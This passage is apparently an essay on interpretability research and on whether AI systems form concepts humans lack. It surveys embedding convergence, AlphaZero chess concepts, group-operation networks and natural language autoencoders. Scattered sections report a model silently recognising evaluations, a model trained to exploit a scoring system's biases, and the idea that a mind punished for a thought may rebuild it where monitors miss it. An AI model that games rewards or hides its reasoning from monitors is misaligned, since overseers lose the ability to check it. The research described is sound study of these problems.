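Benson-Tilsen agreed about the sweater but said that the forces that move the world are stranger, such as religious belief, curiosity, mathematics and resentment, and that theories built on examples like the sweater rarely describe them well. Benson-Tilsen also argued that people choose data because it is easy to read, even when data closer to the core is available, and that collecting data is a different job from constructing ideas. By the end they mostly disagreed about how to divide the work. Benson-Tilsen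 wanted the share of effort spent on questioning basic assumptions and on introspective theory to rise from something like 0% or 2% to 50% or 80%.

Byrnes has the stronger argument on whether legible facts can help, and Benson-Tilsen largely agrees that they can. It is harder to judge whether they help fast enough, because the figures of 30 and 300 years are guesses and neither side offered a way to improve them.

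faul_sname made a more practical point, that no topic is under a streetlight until someone builds one. As an example of a question that people could study by experiment, faul_sname suggested comparing what networks learn from images with what others learn from text. Researchers have since done a lot of this, and it bears on an assumption that the koan needs.

### Would humans and aliens invent the same thing?

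The J-trees argument works only if humans who program computers would arrive at the same structure as the aliens. Blue asks whether J-trees are natural abstractions, which are roughly ideas that any capable mind would tend to form about a subject. Red says they can assume so "to some extent" and moves on.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth expects AIs to mostly share human abstractions. Wentworth puts the chance that they basically won't at perhaps 10–20%, and thinks interpretability would then yield at best weak rules of thumb that fail in new situations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, replied that whether an AI shares a human concept depends on the concept. Yudkowsky wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, but expects less agreement on concepts to do with action, and much less on concepts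 that depend on how the thinker itself works. For example, an AI might have no notion of "easy to understand" because it has nothing like effort.

Benson-Tilsen's proposal uses introspection, which is awkward because introspection studies the concepts on which Yudkowsky expects humans and AIs to differ most. Benson-Tilsen asks for principles that hold for AIs too, but somebody would have to work out which principles hold only for humans.

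*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for convergence. A text embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces for a whole passage, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Different models produce incompatible lists. Jha and colleagues took a million passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by another, and trained a network called vec2vec to translate between them. The network was never given the same passage in both forms. The training favoured translations that looked like the second model's real output, returned to the starting point when translated back, and kept similar passages similar.

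They tested 20 translations among five text models. In 82% to 100% of cases, a passage's translated list was closer to the correct list from the second model than to any of 8,191 others. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, said the original method took a lot of computation and was unstable, and got 96% to 100% with a much simpler one. It groups each model's lists into clusters, matches clusters between the models by how similar each is to the others in its own model, and then fits a linear map that is close to a rotation. This takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor.

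Some of the results are weaker than the headline numbers. In six of the 20 cases, all between models built on the same base, the lists matched 99% or 100% of the time with no translation. On medical records, vec2vec's accuracy was 60% or lower in 18 of the 20 cases, and in two it was 1%. Between the text models and CLIP, which learned partly from images, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%. In an online exchange, one reader said the paper arguably means that aliens don't have alien ontologies (ways of dividing up the world). Wentworth, who believes in natural abstractions, called the paper "probably irrelevant" to the question, because he assumes by default that such papers don't measure what their authors think they do.

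All five text models also learned from human writing, which is a good reason to expect them to agree. Comparing images with text is a harder test. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) took 1,024 images with captions. For each pair, they found the ten images most similar to its image according to a vision model and the ten captions most similar to its caption according to a language model, then counted how many pairs appeared on both lists. The overlap was 13.5%. When they searched among 15 million pairs, it fell to 0.8%. With more pairs to choose from, the closest match to a photo of a car may be another car in the same pose, while the closest match to its caption describes the same model of car. They conclude that the networks share broad categories but organise the details differently.

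Other researchers find a similar mixture:

- Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can score as more similar even when they have nothing in common. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent overall convergence disappeared, though the networks still agreed about which items are neighbours.
- Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that more capable language models do agree more with vision models when the captions are clean and informative. Agreement reached just over 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, against about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.
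- Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, matched images to captions without any paired examples. Vec2vec did little better than chance. Their own method put the correct match about 15% of the way down the list on average, where chance would put it halfway.

A high similarity score doesn't always mean that networks have learned the same ideas. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models with random parameters scored 0.864 on a common measure of similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. Much of the resemblance therefore comes from the models' shared design.

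To the extent that convergence happens, it would help Benson-Tilsen's approach, because people who worked on an AI's problems would tend to arrive at its ideas. It would also help researchers who try to read the AI directly, because more of its features would match ideas they already had or could easily reach. Evidence for convergence is therefore not a reason to prefer either approach.

Direct translation requires the receiver to be able to represent the idea already. Vec2vec could carry over the meaning of "alveolar periostitis", a disease that never appeared in its training data, because the receiving model could already represent it. A person who lacks a concept has no such representation, but might develop one by working on the same problem. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) also point out that two AI systems could converge on a distinction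 that humans still can't adequately describe. They leave open whether real models contain any such distinctions. Their case is more extreme than that of J-trees, which a human could understand.

If convergence fails, Benson-Tilsen's approach is weakened more. People might program computers for a thousand years without needing J-trees. The alien computer would then be the only place to learn about them, however hard its memory is to read.

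## What have researchers recovered from AI systems, and does it answer the doubt?

Benson-Tilsen predicted in 2024 that interpretability research on a real artificial mind would make easy gains, then stall, and "completely grind to a halt" once the mind came up with concepts new to humanity.

A more hopeful commenter thought the field was already heading towards the hard problems. They expected researchers who study how networks change during training, for example, to run into diasystemic novelty eventually. Benson-Tilsen replied that putting off the important problems is understandable but also what streetlighting looks like, and asked for results. The commenter didn't know of any clear progress yet.

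### When the concept is known but the search still misses it

The koan's investigator lacks the concept, but in *The conceptual Doppelgänger problem*, Benson-Tilsen describes how someone who has the right concept could still fail. Suppose researchers want to know whenever an AI is thinking about a coffee cup, and they have found the part of it that represents coffee cups. The AI might still plan how to move the cup without using that part, by calculating paths for an object of a certain density and shape. The machinery that does this calculation is a conceptual Doppelgänger.

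People can have them too. Someone with a brain injury might say they can't see anything, and describe coffee cups only in general terms, yet reach straight for the handle of the cup in front of them. An official might have one idea of a policy for press conferences and another for making decisions.

An exact copy, or Doppelgänger, of a concept would be fairly easy to find, because it would carry the same information as the original. Benson-Tilsen worries more about Doppelgängers that are partial, spread thinly through other skills, encrypted, or rebuilt from simpler parts whenever the mind needs them. Training might create these, because Benson-Tilsen expects that if developers punish a mind for thinking about something, it will find the nearest way to understand the same thing without being punished.

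The essay relies on examples involving people and on thought experiments, so it shows that a detector could fail in this way but not how often this happens.

### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

A clear case of people learning a novel concept from a network's internals would count heavily against Benson-Tilsen's prediction. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to produce one by looking for chess concepts in AlphaZero that humans didn't have. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had already detected many human chess concepts in its activations, although it had not been trained on human games.

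They took two versions of AlphaZero, one 75 rating points stronger than the other, and kept positions where the two preferred different moves. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves, so for each position the researchers had the line of play it preferred and several that it rejected. They then looked for a direction *v* in the activations that separated the two:

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step of the line

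Here *z*⁺ is the list of activations at one step of the preferred line and *z*⁻ is the list at the same step of a rejected line. The dot stands for the same multiply-and-add calculation as in the cat probe. The researchers favoured directions with few nonzero entries. Each direction was a candidate concept, something that the preferred play increased. (They reversed the inequality to find things that it avoided.)

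To find which candidate concepts could be taught, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of the concept's positions, tested it on others, and compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

To check for novelty, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and those from human games 7,857. The researchers kept a concept only if they could rebuild its direction more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human ones, which removed 27.1% of the concepts left after earlier filtering. This is a sensible measure, but it compares games rather than what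 players know. A concept could pass because it combines familiar ideas in a way that grandmasters rarely play.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then studied 13 concepts between them. For each concept, a grandmaster tried about four puzzles, saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and tried about four new puzzles. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

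| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly trivial pawn move weakens Black's king enough for White to give up the queen later and still come out ahead. Without the pawn move, White loses. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept and two of the four new ones.

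It's hard to tell whether the grandmasters learned particular concepts or just learned to play more like AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first round may have primed the grandmasters to look for stranger moves, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible. The study also had no comparison for the grandmasters like the random positions it used for the student network. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a longer preprint of the same study, describes a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about playing for space while a pawn down, then missed AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle for the same concept. But it also reports that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned.

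Red's tests of understanding included using an idea elsewhere and explaining it to someone else. The researchers tested only the first, and only on puzzles that the same method selected. They describe the bishop concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, a description that would not help a chess player much. They concede that it may not be immediately clear what the concept's examples have in common, and that a truly novel concept may need a new term.

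This is still a serious answer to the koan, because the researchers began with activations and did not know what they would find. However, the grandmasters studied chess positions, and the researchers used the activations only to choose which positions to show them. Benson-Tilsen advised Green to work on the right kind of problem, and here a network's internals helped the researchers pick the problems.

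### Three explanations of the same small networks

Other researchers have tried to explain exactly how a network works, which the chess study did not require. They used much smaller networks and a task they understood completely. The task comes from group theory, the mathematics of operations that can be combined and undone. For example, there are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and doing two rearrangements in a row always has the same effect as a single one. The networks have one hidden layer and learn to combine two rearrangements, *x* and *y*.

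Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks use representations, a standard tool that turns each rearrangement *x* into a matrix ρ(*x*). Combining rearrangements then becomes multiplying matrices. On this account, the network gives each possible answer *z* the score

tr(ρ(*x*) ρ(*y*) ρ(*z*)⁻¹)

where "tr" means the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when *z* is the right answer, because the matrices then cancel out. Which representations a network used depended on its random starting point. For a group with 113 elements, four training runs used three or four main representations each, and only one representation turned up in more than one run.

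Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task and gave a different explanation. By "staring at the weights and activations", they noticed that the inputs to one neuron were nearly constant within each of six blocks of rearrangements. They recognised these blocks as the cosets of the Frobenius group of order 20, meaning the equal blocks into which that smaller group divides the full group of rearrangements. Almost every neuron followed the cosets of some smaller group. Each of these neurons helps to check a simple fact about the answer, such as whether the second card ends up in fourth place, and the network combines many such checks. Someone who had never heard of cosets could have seen the same six blocks without knowing what they meant.

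Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argued that both papers were right about single neurons but had not explained how the neurons work together. They noticed that the matrices swap the points in a small set with one another. For rearrangements of four cards, one such set is the corners of a tetrahedron. A neuron built on one of these sets uses a single representation and also follows cosets, so the new account covers both earlier findings.

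They also found a good way to test explanations. Anyone can measure one of these networks' accuracy by trying every pair of inputs, but someone who understands the network should be able to prove its accuracy with less work. Wu and colleagues turned explanations into programs that guarantee a minimum accuracy, and ran them on 100 networks. Trying every pair took 2.2 seconds on average, while the program based on their own explanation took 0.75 seconds. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but nothing for about half. A program based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network.

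Wu and colleagues accept that a weak guarantee isn't strong evidence against an explanation, because they may have translated the explanation into a program badly. But they repeated experiments in which Stander and colleagues had altered the networks to test the coset account, and got broadly similar results even on a network for which that account could not be right.

The two accounts no longer look like rivals, since *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying them. But Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks they examined, and theorists are still working on how training produces these solutions. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies this question for every finite group, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) invites mathematicians to work out which representations a network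 will learn, and with what probability.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to read a large model the same way. The first two explanations were incomplete even though the researchers had every number, an exact description of the task and textbook mathematics to compare with. However, Wu and colleagues did get a new idea from studying the networks' weights, the small sets of points for which they had to coin the name "ρ-sets". A mathematician could easily assemble this idea from familiar ones, so it is not a novel concept in the koan's sense.

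### Getting a model to put activations into words

Researchers have recently begun training language models to describe activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) insert activations into a model's prompt in place of ordinary words and train the model to answer questions about them, but someone still has to think of the questions.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that requirement. They use two copies of the model they want to study. One turns a list of activations into a few snippets of English, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the English alone. Training rewards both for accurate rebuilding, which the researchers score as

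1 − (average squared error) ÷ (average squared error from always guessing the mean)

A perfect score is 1. The method reached 0.6 to 0.8 on three of Anthropic's Claude models.

It has led to at least one discovery. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. One of these prompts mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed vodka to champagne. They suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

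The researchers also looked for signs that the model recognised a test without saying so. The descriptions suggested this in 4% of ordinary coding sessions. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they suggested it in more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its output.

The method can also miss a known concept. Anthropic had trained one model to do whatever it believed a scoring system was biased towards, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Descriptions of a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned the scoring system's biases as a general phenomenon, but descriptions of a later layer often mentioned only particular biases. An investigator who read only the later layer would have missed the general concept while the model went on acting on it, though this case isn't quite a conceptual Doppelgänger.

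All these examples involve ideas that people already had. In principle, the method could also express an idea for which English has no word, because a few sentences can describe it and training rewards any text that helps the second copy rebuild the activations. But the reward doesn't depend on whether a person can understand the text, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the rebuilding improved. The researchers now start by training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalise the describing copy for drifting too far from how it wrote after this training. This keeps the text readable, but probably also pulls it towards what an existing model would write.

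Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a more basic objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Rebuilding activations from a description shows that the description picks out the right activations, not that it correctly explains what they do. A library's shelf mark similarly picks out a book without explaining its contents. The evidence from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is mixed on this. Deleting true claims from a description hurt the rebuilding more than deleting false ones, so truth matters somewhat. But false claims related to the text helped more than unrelated false claims, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

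Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that some information in activations may be "unverbalizable". They call this speculative and say it hasn't been a barrier in their audits so far, but in those audits they were mostly looking for familiar things such as deception. The 20% to 40% of the variation that the second copy fails to rebuild might contain ideas that can't be expressed in English, or it might be noise.

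Another Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), ties activations to single words. For each word or word piece in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated the direction in the activations that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to produce it now or later. They could then turn any list of activations into a ranked list of words. When they suppressed these directions, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at more complex reasoning.

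If today's models do use mostly named concepts in complex reasoning, novel concepts may not be much of a problem yet. But most of the model's features lie outside this set of directions. The basic method can also only choose from the model's existing vocabulary, so a novel concept would at best appear as a few related words.

### If language models are not minds

Benson-Tilsen could accept all of this and still hold to the prediction. In the 2024 comments, Benson-Tilsen called it a "dealbreaker" that interpretability "isn't studying minds", and said the research would be much more relevant if language models were minds. faul_sname thought that a lot depended on how far language models do the same sort of thing as human brains or as future, more powerful AIs. By contrast, Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes activations as encoding "Claude's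 thoughts".

Benson-Tilsen's position makes the prediction hard to test. If the prediction applies only to minds, and language models aren't minds, then neither success nor failure with a language model is evidence about it. The same goes for AlphaZero and the group networks.

The claim that language models are too different from future AI for studying them to matter has also become less plausible since 2024, because AI systems now do original mathematics. This doesn't show that the systems have ideas humans lack, since a proof can combine known concepts in a new way without introducing a novel one.

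Mathematicians can learn from an AI's proof by reading it, without studying the model's activations. This is consistent with the koan, in which Red objects to recordings of a computer's memory, not to written explanations. AlphaZero outputs only moves and evaluations, so Schut and colleagues had to look inside it for concepts. A language model can write out its reasoning, so its output is usually a much better source to learn from. But a proof only needs to include the steps that establish the theorem, and may leave out the idea that led the model to try them.
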